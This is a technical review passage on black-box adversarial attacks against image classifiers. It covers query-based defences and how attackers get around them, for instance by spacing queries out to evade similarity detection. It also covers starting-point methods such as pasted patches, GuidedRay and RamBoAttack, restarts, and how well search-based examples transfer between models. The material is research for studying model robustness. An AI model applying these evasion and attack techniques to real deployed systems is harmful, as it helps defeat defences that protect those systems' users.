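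The defence also makes the confidence scores less reliable for honest users. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. That may not matter in a photo app, but it could in a medical system where doctors rely on the confidence scores.

Another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, introduced by Sizhe Chen and colleagues in 2022, adjusts the logits so that the attacker's objective gives a misleading search direction. In one version, the scores seem to improve as the attacker moves away from the boundary, so the attacker can respond by moving in the direction that makes the scores worse. In another, the misleading slope changes direction repeatedly, like a sine wave, which creates false low points where a search gets stuck.

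Dashtbani and colleagues tested the wave-shaped version on CIFAR-10, where it cut Square Attack's success rate to 45.8%. They then changed the search so that it reversed direction after ten failed steps in a row, accepting worse scores until it had climbed out of the false low point. This raised the success rate to 81.4%, but the attack needed an average of 2,946 queries, about 26 times as many as on the undefended network.

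Defences that change a model's scores but not its labels do nothing to stop RayS and other label-only attacks. Adding noise to the image can change labels near the boundary, but it doesn't fully stop these attacks either. Zheng and colleagues found that RayS still succeeded on more than 70% of targeted attempts against every defence they tested, including added noise and adversarial training.

### Detecting similar queries

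A defender can also look for the search itself, because an attack sends the model many slightly different versions of one image, which is unusual in ordinary use. Qin and colleagues describe two detection methods from around 2020 that compare each new query with earlier ones and flag those that are too similar. A third, AdvMind, uses the stored queries to infer the attacker's goal.

Detection works well alongside random noise or scaling. An attacker who averages ten answers per candidate has to submit the same image ten times, and exact copies are the easiest queries to recognize. Dashtbani and colleagues similarly argue that the extra queries needed to average out the randomness in their own defence make an attack more conspicuous.

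The attacker's simplest response is to space out the queries. Qin and colleagues point out that long intervals between related queries force the defender to store and search a long history, which takes a lot of storage and computation. An attacker who needs only about 75 queries can spread them over several weeks, and the defender then has to compare each new image with several weeks of traffic to catch the attack.

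## Choosing where the search starts

The 2023 survey's warning that it can be "difficult to find an appropriate search start point" covers two problems. An attacker may have trouble finding any point from which the search can run, or may find one easily but get a poor result because the search gets stuck near it.

### Any start, or a good one

Finding a starting point is trivial in an untargeted score-based attack, because the attacker can begin with the original image. A label-only attack has to start from an input that the model already gives a label the attacker wants. Noise often works for an untargeted attack, but Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, points out that it is very unlikely to produce one particular class. A targeted attack therefore usually needs a real image of the target class, and some attacks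 can't use even that directly.

The second problem arises because the search has many local optima, as Zarzecki and Arabas found when they repeated a local search on one image. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, built a model with only two input values that makes the trap easy to see. Its decision boundary is the curve

z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³

The target class lies above the curve and the original input below it. The curve has one valley about 2.0 deep near z₁ = 0.1 and another about 2.9 deep near z₁ = 1.7. The ridge between them rises to zero at z₁ = 1. An attacker who goes down the wrong valley has to move away from the original to reach the other one.

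Vo and colleagues ran three label-only attacks on this model 100,000 times each, from the same starting point with different random seeds. Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT, which estimates gradients, never found the closest point in the target class. HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. All three could find it from other starting points.

Attackers have several options, which differ mainly in what they require:

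| Start | What the attacker needs | Valid for a targeted label-only attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Nothing extra | No |
| Noise or stripes | Nothing extra | Almost never |
| Picture of the target class | One such picture | Yes, but usually far from the original |
| Part of such a picture, pasted in | Several pictures and a surrogate model | Usually |
| Example made on a surrogate model | One or more models for the same task | Only if it also fools the target model |
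| Restarts | More queries | Depends on the start being repeated |

### Noise and stripes

Square Attack begins with vertical stripes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, using four starting patterns and keeping everything else the same. The attack succeeded on every image with all four patterns.

| Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
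|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Random noise | 91 | 26 |

Across ten runs of the standard attack with different random seeds, the average number of queries had a standard deviation of only 2 and the median had one of 1, so chance doesn't explain the advantage of the vertical stripes. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this advantage to convolutional networks being particularly sensitive to such patterns.

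Starting from stripes helps most on easy images. Compared with starting from noise, it cuts the median number of queries by more than half but the average by only a fifth. When the attacker changed scattered pixels instead of squares, stripes cut the median from 132 to 48 but raised the average slightly, from 393 to 401. On a hard image, the attacker spends most of the queries on the later search, so the start makes little difference.

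Under an ℓ₂ budget, the start matters even less. The recommended start, a grid of small patterns, averaged 616 queries, compared with 655 for stripes, 660 for random signs and 696 for Gaussian noise. But over ten repeated runs, the grid averaged 638 queries with a standard deviation of 12, so the 616 came from a rather lucky run, and the gap between the grid and the stripes may be mostly chance.

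The pattern is similar for untargeted attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. RayS begins by raising every pixel value. Yuan and colleagues instead added noise to the original image, used the signs of the noise as a direction, and tried up to 50 such directions before starting the RayS search. After 1,000 queries, this change raised the success rate from 23.0% to 28.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.3% to 49.5% on CIFAR-100, while on ImageNet the rate was 67.6% for both versions. By 5,000 queries, the gains had shrunk to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

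### Pasting in part of another picture

Starting from a full picture of the target class solves the first problem, but that picture is usually far from the original image. Brunner chose the closest such picture in the ImageNet validation set, and its ℓ₂ distance to the original was still routinely above 100. An attack counted as successful when this distance fell below 25.89, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.05 per pixel value in an image 299 pixels wide.

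Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, proposed copying only a small patch from the other picture. They report that this reduced the number of queries for a recent version of Boundary Attack by 81%. Brunner's thesis describes how to make the patch:

1. Take several pictures of the target class and use a surrogate model to find the pixels that most affect its answer, such as an animal's face.
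2. Cut those regions out, resize and move them at random, and blend them into the original to make 50 candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by their distance from the original and drop any that the surrogate doesn't assign to the target class.
4. Submit the rest to the target model in order, until one gets the target label.

The last step usually takes fewer than ten queries. The surrogate's task is easier here than in a transfer attack, because it only has to identify the part of a lion that makes it recognizable. An attacker without a surrogate could presumably cut out the face by hand.

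Brunner tested the method in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 200 images and up to 15,000 queries per image. The "improved" attack in the table is a Boundary Attack that uses smoother noise, concentrates on the pixels that still differ from the original, and uses a surrogate model's gradient to guide the search.

| Attack | Start | Success after 500 queries | Success after 15,000 | Median queries |
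|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Closest picture | 2% | 35% | about 25,400 |
| Boundary Attack | Pasted patch | 28% | 54% | 6,574 |
| Improved | Closest picture | 5% | 94% | 3,906 |
| Improved | Pasted patch | 37% | 95% | 1,093 |

The patch cut the median by about 70% in both cases, but it hardly changed the improved attack's final success rate, so a poor start mostly slowed that attack. In one example, the original was a photograph of a water bottle. An attack that started from a full picture of a lion needed 5,000 queries to get within a distance of 29.3 of the original, while one that started with a pasted patch began at a distance of 29.5.

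Some of the early successes are debatable. One start, a photograph of a tow truck with a small terrier's head in a corner, was at an ℓ₂ distance of only 13.75 from the original, so it met the success criterion before the search began. A person who noticed the dog might not call "terrier" a mistake. A large change to a few pixels can have a smaller ℓ₂ norm than a faint change across the whole picture. The same patch would usually far exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

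### Starting from an example made on another model

A transfer attack needs only one query if the example made on the surrogate also fools the target. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) asked whether the examples that fail are still useful starting points for a search. Models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, so a failed example may still be closer to the target class than the original is.

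For each image, they ran 100 steps of PGD on several surrogates at once. If the result failed on the target model, they used it as the start of a query attack but still measured the perturbation budget from the original image. They aimed for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. The table gives the average queries per success, leaving out the examples that worked without the query attack.

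| Dataset | AutoZOOM, original image | AutoZOOM, surrogate start | NES, original image | NES, surrogate start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,248 | 770 | 8,254 | 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,143 | 781 | 1,632 | 934 |
| ImageNet | 45,166 | 31,174 | 19,030 | 14,939 |

Even a failed example was usually a better start than the original image. On MNIST, the original was the better start for at most 28 of 1,000 images. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the examples worked immediately, but starting from the failures still saved 31% of the queries for one attack and 21% for the other. Suya and colleagues write that the total number of queries fell by at least a third on all normally trained models, but their ImageNet figures give reductions of 32% and 23%.

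AutoZOOM and NES both estimate gradients, so results with them aren't direct evidence about search-based attacks. Suya and colleagues expect SimBA and the corner search to benefit too, but did not test them. A better start should help any method that moves gradually, though Square Attack might gain less because its early squares overwrite large parts of the starting pattern.

The surrogates also have to resemble the target. When the target was a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, starting points made on ordinary surrogates saved only 3.8% of AutoZOOM's queries and 0.7% of NES's. With surrogates trained to resist attacks, the savings rose to 20.5% and 32.1%. But against an ordinary target, these surrogates saved about half as much as ordinary ones did. None of the 31 possible combinations of five surrogates produced examples that worked well on both kinds of target, which is a problem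 for an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained.

Later attacks continue in this direction. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) reports about five times the success rate of earlier label-only attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. Yuan and colleagues say it relies on a pretrained surrogate model. *GSBAK* (2025), a score-based attack on a model's top K labels, uses its own gradient-based methods to find a good first point on the decision boundary.

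### GuidedRay: finding a direction that reaches the target class

A targeted version of RayS can't start directly from a picture of the target class, because RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. Suppose two pixels are both 0.5 in the original, and 0.9 and 0.45 in a target picture. The signs of the differences are (+, −). A ray from the original in that direction passes through (0.9, 0.1) but never through (0.9, 0.45), so it may miss the target class.

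Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens in their September 2026 paper on GuidedRay, an attack designed to find a direction that does reach the target class. For each of 5,000 original images per dataset, they used the signs of its difference from another picture as a direction and checked 200 points along that ray. The table shows how often at least one of those points got the target label.

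| Picture used to choose the direction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a class other than the target | 21.5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| From the target class | 38.7% | 11.9% | 10.1% |

On ImageNet, a target-class picture made success about 19 times as likely, but nine directions in ten still missed. GuidedRay therefore tries many:

1. Pick one of the available target-class pictures and alter it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or changing its colours.
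2. Take the signs of the difference between the altered picture and the original as a direction.
3. Submit one point on the ray, at the same ℓ₂ distance from the original as the altered picture. This is the "Fast Test".
4. If the model gives the target label, measure the direction's radius by binary search and begin flipping blocks of signs, as in RayS. Otherwise, discard the direction and return to step 1.

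GuidedRay was compared with RayS and four other label-only attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. Bounce, in the table, is a label-only attack from 2024. The success rates are for targeted attacks with 5,000 queries.

| Dataset and ε | RayS | Best of the other four | GuidedRay, one picture | GuidedRay, several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 38.9% | 69.5% (Bounce) | 81.0% | 91.1% (10 pictures) |
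| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 3.0% | 26.1% (Bounce) | 30.4% | 49.1% (50 pictures) |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 0% | 35.5% (HopSkipJump) | 40.2% | 77.4% (30 pictures) |

GuidedRay also led at 500, 1,000 and 3,000 queries. Against two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 5.7% of images, while none of the other four exceeded 1.3%.

The ImageNet budget was large, since a change of 0.2 is easy to see. The last column also isn't a fair comparison with the other attacks, which used only one picture each. An attacker with 30 pictures could start HopSkipJump from the closest one, as Brunner did with Boundary Attack, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

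On ImageNet, the main difficulty was finding a valid direction, and the attack nearly always succeeded once it had one. In a separate test that allowed 10,000 queries just for finding a direction, GuidedRay found one for 42.0% of images with one picture and 75.1% with ten. The complete attack succeeded on 40.2% and 71.4% after only 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-100 with ten pictures, GuidedRay found a direction for 61.3% of images, but the complete attack succeeded on only 42.8%.

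Bounce and HopSkipJump start at the target picture, so they don't face this limit, and their success rates could keep rising after GuidedRay's stops. On CIFAR-100, Bounce reached a 30% success rate after 5,679 queries, not far behind GuidedRay, which needed 4,824. The published comparison of success rates stops at 5,000 queries.

### What the ablations add

One ablation gave RayS the signs from a single target-class image as its starting direction, without alterations or the Fast Test. On CIFAR-100, this improved only modestly on ordinary RayS and performed well below GuidedRay, so most of GuidedRay's gain came from trying many directions.

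Another variant kept GuidedRay's starting stage but replaced the later search with one that flips random blocks of signs. At 5,000 queries, the success rate fell from 81.0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. Both lower rates are still far above those for RayS, so the better start helps even with a cruder search.

With a limit of 10,000 queries for the starting stage on CIFAR-10, RayS found a valid direction for 41.6% of images, while GuidedRay found one for 90.6% with one picture and 98.5% with ten. Yuan and colleagues report that this stage took RayS 5,848 queries on average and GuidedRay 334 with ten pictures. Those averages count each failure as 10,000 queries. Excluding failures, GuidedRay's average works out at about 390 queries with one picture and 190 with ten.

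Changing the colours worked best of the four alterations on all three datasets when each was used alone. A random mixture of all four did even better on ImageNet, and the researchers made it the default so that an attacker wouldn't have to choose one.

The acceptance rates reported for the Fast Test don't fit Yuan and colleagues' other results. They report that this single query accepted 42.7% of directions from target-class pictures on CIFAR-10, 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 47.2% on ImageNet. Yet when they checked 200 points along each ray, only 10.1% of ImageNet directions reached the target class. Testing one point can't succeed nearly five times as often as scanning the whole ray. The acceptance rates would make sense if they were percentages of only the directions that reach the target class. The test would then accept roughly 5% of all ImageNet directions and miss about half of those that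 reach the target class.

### Why 200 attempts can all fail

Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues helps explain why some searches never find a starting point. In each of 100 trials on CIFAR-10, they made a pool of candidate directions from target-class images and sorted them by how many of their signs differed from those of the first direction. They then compared sets of 200 directions with low, medium and high diversity.

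If directions succeeded independently with probability p, a set of 200 would fail completely with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. In the low-diversity sets, 38.1% of directions succeeded, which gives

0.619²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴²

But 27 of the 100 sets failed, so the directions were clearly far from independent. One way to measure this is to solve (1 − p)ᵐ = the observed failure rate, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and m is the number of independent attempts that would all fail as often as the whole set did.

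| Diversity of the set | Signs that differ between two directions, on average | Directions that succeed | Sets that fail | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 38.1% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Medium | 25% | 39.4% | 8% | 5.0 |
| High | 34% | 40.3% | 2% | 7.6 |

Two hundred low-diversity directions were therefore equivalent to about three independent ones. Diversity spread the successes over more trials but didn't make a typical direction better, since the share of successful directions hardly changed between the groups.

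On CIFAR-10, failures cluster mostly because the candidates are near-copies, so if one misses, they all miss. Less of the clustering comes from combinations of original image and target class that are hard whatever direction the attacker tries. The three groups came from the same pools, so they involved the same originals and target classes. Yet in at least 25 of the 27 trials where the low-diversity set failed, the high-diversity set contained a direction that worked.

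That diversity probably came partly from using different pictures. The pools included noisy copies of the first picture, mixtures with other target-class pictures, and other pictures on their own. The noisy copies would tend to fall in the low-diversity group and the separate pictures in the high-diversity one. This explanation fits the large gains from extra pictures in the main tests.

Hard combinations matter more on the other two datasets. Even high-diversity sets failed in 50% of trials on CIFAR-100 and 45% on ImageNet. If each direction succeeded independently at the rate measured for single target-class pictures (11.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.1% on ImageNet), all the directions in a set would fail less than once in a billion sets. Some of these cases are hard only for the pictures tried, since GuidedRay found a valid direction much more often with ten pictures than with one. But even with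 ten pictures, GuidedRay still found no valid direction for a quarter of the ImageNet images after 10,000 queries.

### Hard pairs of images

Vo and colleagues directly studied hard cases of the second problem. They started with a valid picture of the target class and called a pair of original and starting images hard if an attack couldn't bring the two within a chosen distance in a set number of queries. On CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ₂ distance of 0.9 and 50,000 queries.

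An ℓ₂ distance of 0.9 corresponds to a typical change of about four levels per pixel value, so an attack can fail this test and still produce a fairly small perturbation. But earlier papers reported median distances below 0.3 for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump after only 10,000 queries. A median can be low even if an attack does badly on a large minority of images.

Some combinations of classes had more hard pairs than others, and more queries didn't necessarily help. In one attempt to make a network classify a car as a dog, the gradient estimators stopped improving well before 100,000 queries. Vo and colleagues suggest that the slope becomes very small near a local optimum or a flat stretch of boundary, so the estimate of its direction is mostly noise.

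Whether a pair is hard also depends on the attack. Boundary Attack got closer to a photograph of a car when it started from one photograph of a dog, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump got closer when they started from another. When the researchers tried ten starting images for each of 100 hard originals, the final distances varied widely. They knew of no method for choosing a good starting image in advance, and testing many starting images uses queries and makes the attack easier to detect.

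Their own attack, RamBoAttack, tries to escape from a bad start. It begins with a gradient estimator and, when that stops making progress, switches to a block search:

1. Choose several small square blocks at random, each in one colour channel.
2. Move every value in those blocks by a fixed amount towards its value in the original image.
3. If the whole image is now closer to the original, submit it. Otherwise, skip the query.
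4. Keep the change if the model still gives the target label. Reduce the size of the change after each pass over the image.

Once this search also slows down, a gradient estimator refines the result. On the two-value model, RamBoAttack reached or nearly reached the closest point in all 100,000 runs. Changing one value at a time let it move in directions other than that of the estimated slope.

Across the CIFAR-10 test set, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard pairs as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump at distances from 0.9 to 1.1. It left a fifth as many at 0.8 and half as many at 0.7, and many pairs remained hard at these smaller perturbations. These counts are better evidence than the paper's tests on pairs chosen because the older attacks had failed on them, since that choice was bound to favour a new method.

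### When a restart helps

Restarting is the simplest response to a bad start. The attacker needs no extra pictures or models, but each new attempt adds queries and may fail for the same reason as the last.

Brunner tested this with pure transfer attacks on the 200 ImageNet images. Each attempt ran PGD on a surrogate from a slightly altered version of the original and submitted the results to the target model. With one surrogate, the success rate was 18% after 500 queries and 37% after 15,000. With two surrogates, it rose from 48% to 62%. If each block of 500 queries had an independent 18% chance of success on each image, the single-surrogate rate would have reached 99.7% after 15,000 queries. Small changes to the start made little difference on many images, probably because every restart relied on the same surrogate.

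For Square Attack, the value of restarts depends on the model and the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack with ten random seeds on 1,000 digits, against a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network's accuracy averaged 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If every digit had had the same 13% chance of fooling the network in each run, the standard deviation would have been about 1.1 points. The attack must therefore have succeeded on nearly the same digits each time, and a few more restarts would add little.

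With an ℓ₂ budget of 2.0, accuracy on the same network averaged 16.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That deviation is close to the 1.2 points expected if chance decided each digit's outcome independently. Many of the digits still classified correctly after one run would probably be misclassified after another, so restarts are worth the queries at this budget.

An attacker who doesn't care which images to attack can skip the hard ones. Suya and colleagues considered an attacker who wants 10 successful ImageNet examples from a pool of 100 images. Attacking the most promising images first took over 70% fewer queries than attacking them in random order.

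## Whether the results transfer to other models

So far, each attack has needed its own search on the model it was meant to fool. If the resulting adversarial example also fools other models, the attacker can reuse it on them without searching again. Wang and colleagues write in their 2023 survey that search-based attacks are "highly transferable".

Researchers use "transfer" in at least three senses. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the one defined earlier, the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target. If 200 examples fool a ResNet-50 and 57 of them also fool a VGG-16, the transfer rate is 57/200, or 28.5%.

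An adversarial example found on one model can also serve as the starting point for a new search on the target, as in hybrid batch attacks. Square Attack works on many networks, but Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a new search on each one, so their results don't show whether an example found on one network would fool another.

Even in Gu and colleagues' sense, some transfers are harder than others. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) distinguishes eight cases, according to whether the attacker's and victim's models share a dataset, an architecture and a class balance. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reduces these to four by keeping the class balance the same. Most published transfer rates are for models with different architectures trained on the same dataset, which is easier for the attacker than when the datasets differ too.

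### FeaCP and HAG

The survey's example of a highly transferable search-based attack is FeaCP. The attacker picks correctly classified images g₁, g₂ and so on from other classes and blends them with the original x:

x_adv = λ₀ ⊙ x + λ₁ ⊙ g₁ + λ₂ ⊙ g₂ + …

Here ⊙ means multiplying value by value, and the weights for each pixel value add up to 1. If a pixel is 0.20 in the original and 0.80 and 0.50 in two other images, weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 make it 0.248. The weights can differ from pixel to pixel, so the attacker can blend in more of another image where doing so most affects the model's output.

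FeaCP's inventors wanted to find and repair weak spots near a model's decision boundary. Wang and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack and give no transfer rate for it. They list its strengths as showing where adversarial examples lie and working in both image classification and sentiment analysis. They may have confused the second strength, which concerns how widely the method applies, with transferability.

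The survey describes hash adversary generation (HAG) as highly transferable. Yang, Liu and colleagues introduced HAG in 2020 to attack image-retrieval systems. Given a query picture, such a system returns the stored pictures whose binary codes differ from the query's in the fewest bits. HAG changes the query picture slightly so that its code moves away from the original and the system returns unrelated pictures.

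HAG relies on gradients, so it isn't a search-based attack in the sense used here. The survey's table lists it as black-box, but *BadHash* (2022) lists it as white-box. According to Wang and colleagues, its perturbations transfer best between networks that have the same architecture but produce codes of different lengths. Transfer between such networks is a fairly easy test, because they probably learn similar features.

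Other attacks on image retrieval have much more difficulty transferring between architectures. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) reports that its perturbations worked about equally well across code lengths. But perturbations made on an AlexNet-based system raised the retrieval score for the target label by only 8.84% on a VGG-based one, and those from DHTA, an older attack, raised it by 0.47%.

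FeaCP and HAG therefore provide almost no support for the survey's claim. NSGA-PSO, which combines a genetic algorithm with a particle swarm, would have been a better example, since the survey reports "satisfactory transferability" between networks for it. Wang and colleagues also say that gradient-based and constrained-optimization attacks transfer well, so even by their account, transferability isn't a special advantage of search.

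### Measured rates for search-based attacks

Direct measurements of transfer are scarce, especially for SimBA, the one-pixel attack and Boundary Attack. The clearest figures are for QuEry Attack, an evolutionary relative of Square Attack. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) introduced it. The attack starts with 70 copies of the image, each with random vertical stripes. It makes new candidates by swapping stretches of pixels between copies and adding random squares, and it stops as soon as one candidate fools the model.

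Lapid and colleagues tested transfer on 200 ImageNet images that both the source and target models classified correctly. The table also shows how many queries the same attack typically needed when run directly on the target model.

| ε (out of 255) | ResNet-50 to VGG-16-BN | Median queries, VGG-16-BN directly | VGG-16-BN to Inception-v3 | Median queries, Inception-v3 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
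| 6 | 28.5% | 77 | 12.5% | 276 |
| 12 | 61.5% | 1 | 30.0% | 22 |
| 18 | 81.5% | 1 | 46.5% | 2 |
| 24 | 90.0% | 1 | 59.0% | 1 |

A third pair of models had rates between these two. At ε = 24, the median of one query means that the first set of random stripes fooled the target on at least half of the images. An attacker could therefore have fooled Inception-v3 about half the time without a source model or a search, compared with 59% for the transferred examples. The result against VGG-16-BN has the same problem even at ε = 12.

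The transfer rates at ε = 6, between one in eight and two in seven examples, are more informative because random stripes rarely work at that size. A better test would also report how often random stripes fool the target without the search, to show how much the search adds.

In *STBA*, Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested transfer more widely. For each of four image datasets, they made examples on eight models, four of them trained to resist attacks, and tried the examples on the other models, allowing up to 1,000 queries per example. NPAttack transferred best among the older attacks. Its highest rates for any pair of models were 66% on CIFAR-10, 84% on CIFAR-100, 47% on STL-10 and 26% on ImageNet. The paper describes the transfer of the other older attacks, including Square Attack and Sparse-RS, as poor.

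Liu, Lam and colleagues say the older attacks transfer less well because they depend too heavily on feedback from the model under attack. But their own attack, STBA, also depends on such feedback, and its best transfer rates were 74%, 83%, 57% and 73%. STBA moves pixels slightly instead of adding noise, so the type of change may matter more than the feedback. The researchers also found that examples made on models trained to resist attacks transferred better than those made on ordinary models.

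Adversarial examples produced by evolution can transfer about as well as those from a gradient attack. *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020) describes an attack whose transfer rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were close to those of MI-FGSM, a common gradient method, and higher than those of ZOO. But Lapid and colleagues point out that the attack uses evolution to approximate the gradient, so it is only partly a search in the sense used in this report.

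### Gradient attacks built to transfer

Attackers who want transferable examples usually choose methods designed for that purpose. A February 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sorts more than a hundred such methods into six categories, none of which is search-based. It treats attacks that query the target's scores or labels as an alternative to transfer attacks.

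The table compares the methods under the same conditions. It shows how often each network misclassified untargeted adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 images with ε = 16/255. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
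| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which means that each step also depends on the earlier gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attacker then moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of gₜ₊₁ at that pixel. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. MEF searches for examples whose close neighbours also fool the source model, and OPS uses gradients from many randomly altered versions of the image and model.

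QuEry Attack's transfer rates from ResNet-50 to VGG-16-BN were 61.5% at ε = 12 and 81.5% at ε = 18, so at ε = 16 it would probably do better than MI-FGSM but worse than MEF or OPS. The studies used different images and slightly different VGG networks, and much of QuEry Attack's success at that perturbation size may come from the stripes. Even so, its figures are comparable with those of simple gradient attacks, though well below those of the best transfer methods, so they don't support the idea that search-based examples transfer unusually badly.

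The choice of models can also change the ranking. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while those made on Inception-v2 transferred much less well to VGG. In Lapid and colleagues' tests, by contrast, transfer was weakest from VGG-16-BN to Inception-v3. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset. A claim that a whole family of attacks is "highly transferable" needs tests on many pairs of models.

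### Unfair comparisons

Many papers on transfer attacks compare a new method with weak or unsuitable alternatives. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer gradient attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM. Across thirteen models and defences, VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM. Some researchers whose methods transform the input image compared them only with plain gradient attacks, leaving out the stronger attacks that also transform the image.

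Those averages include the ResNet-50 that the attacker used to make the examples, so they mix success on the source model with transfer to other models. With the ResNet-50 included, FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM averages 27.7%. Excluding it lowers the averages to 28.7% and 21.7%, which widens FGSM's lead from 2.6 to 7.0 percentage points.

The measured transfer rate also depends on how success is defined. Gu and colleagues count only examples that fooled the source model, while the February 2026 review counts every example that the target gets wrong. Under the review's definition, FGSM fooled the target, VGG-16, more often than it fooled the source, ResNet-50, so at least 5.4% of the images fooled only VGG-16. Gu and colleagues wouldn't count those images as transfers.

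The attack may not have caused all of the errors. One adversarially trained model in the review misclassified 40.0% of the FGSM examples, 39.7% of the I-FGSM examples and 40.6% of the MI-FGSM examples. Such similar rates suggest that the model also misclassifies many of the original images. Lapid and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that both models classified correctly.

### Stopping at the first success

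Most search-based attacks are likely to transfer poorly because the search stops when the source model first makes a mistake. The example therefore ends up just past that model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may be a little farther away.

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts a and b, neither of which may exceed 2. Model A makes a mistake when 3a + b reaches 6, and model B when a + 3b reaches 6. A search on A that raises a first will succeed at (2, 0), where A's sum is 6 but B's is only 2. If the attacker continues the search and raises b to 2 as well, both sums are 8 and both models make a mistake.

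Changing the input further doesn't always help. If B's sum were a − 3b instead, the same extra change would reduce it from 2 to −4. The attacker would be more certain of fooling A but less likely to fool B.

This problem should affect label-only attacks most, because many of them search for points as close to the boundary as possible, and a label doesn't show how far past the boundary a point is. A RayS attacker could still use any unused perturbation budget. If the search finds a misclassified image at a radius of 0.03 and ε is 0.05, the attacker can move farther along the same ray and use one query to check that the model still misclassifies it.

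Some evidence suggests that stopping early makes attacks transfer less often. In the 2020 paper on differential evolution, the Carlini & Wagner attack and ZOO, which both try to keep the perturbation small, transferred less often than the momentum-based attacks and needed larger perturbations to transfer well. The attacks differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early.

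Stopping early can't fully explain the poor transfer, because I-FGSM runs for all ten steps, even after the source model makes a mistake. It fooled the ResNet-50 about twice as often as one-step FGSM did, but transferred to VGG-16 much less often. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* also found that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. The extra steps seem to exploit details of the source model that other models don't share.

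*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different models pointed in unrelated directions, but their decision boundaries lined up well. An attack that closely follows one model's gradient may therefore have little effect on the others. Square Attack and QuEry Attack make broad, uniform changes that can't follow every detail of a gradient, which might make them less prone to overfitting to one model. No one seems to have tested this directly.

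A search could borrow MEF's idea and score each candidate by the average result for several slightly altered copies. This would favour candidates that still work after small changes, but with ten copies, each step would take ten queries.

### Searching against several models

A more direct approach is to require each candidate to fool several models. With K source models, the attacker can lower the sum

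L₁(x) + L₂(x) + … + L_K(x)

and keep a change only if the total falls. A change that exploits a quirk of one model is then less likely to survive. Each candidate needs K queries, one for each model.

Using several source models works well for gradient attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* recommends it to increase transfer, and a second surrogate model helped considerably in Brunner's transfer tests.

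There is much less evidence on whether search-based attacks transfer, probably because attackers who rely on transfer rarely need to search. An attacker with several surrogate models on their own computer can usually calculate the models' gradients, which is faster than searching. Searching makes more sense if the surrogates have no useful gradient, or if the attacker can query one company's model cheaply and wants to fool another's.

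### Features that people can recognize

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that search-based attacks find something that models share. The researchers averaged the perturbations they made for the same image on 270 ImageNet models. A perturbation from one model usually looks like noise, but the average often showed the outline of the object in the original image, such as a shark or a frog. The outline tended to appear with light and dark areas swapped, so adding it to the image made the object fainter.

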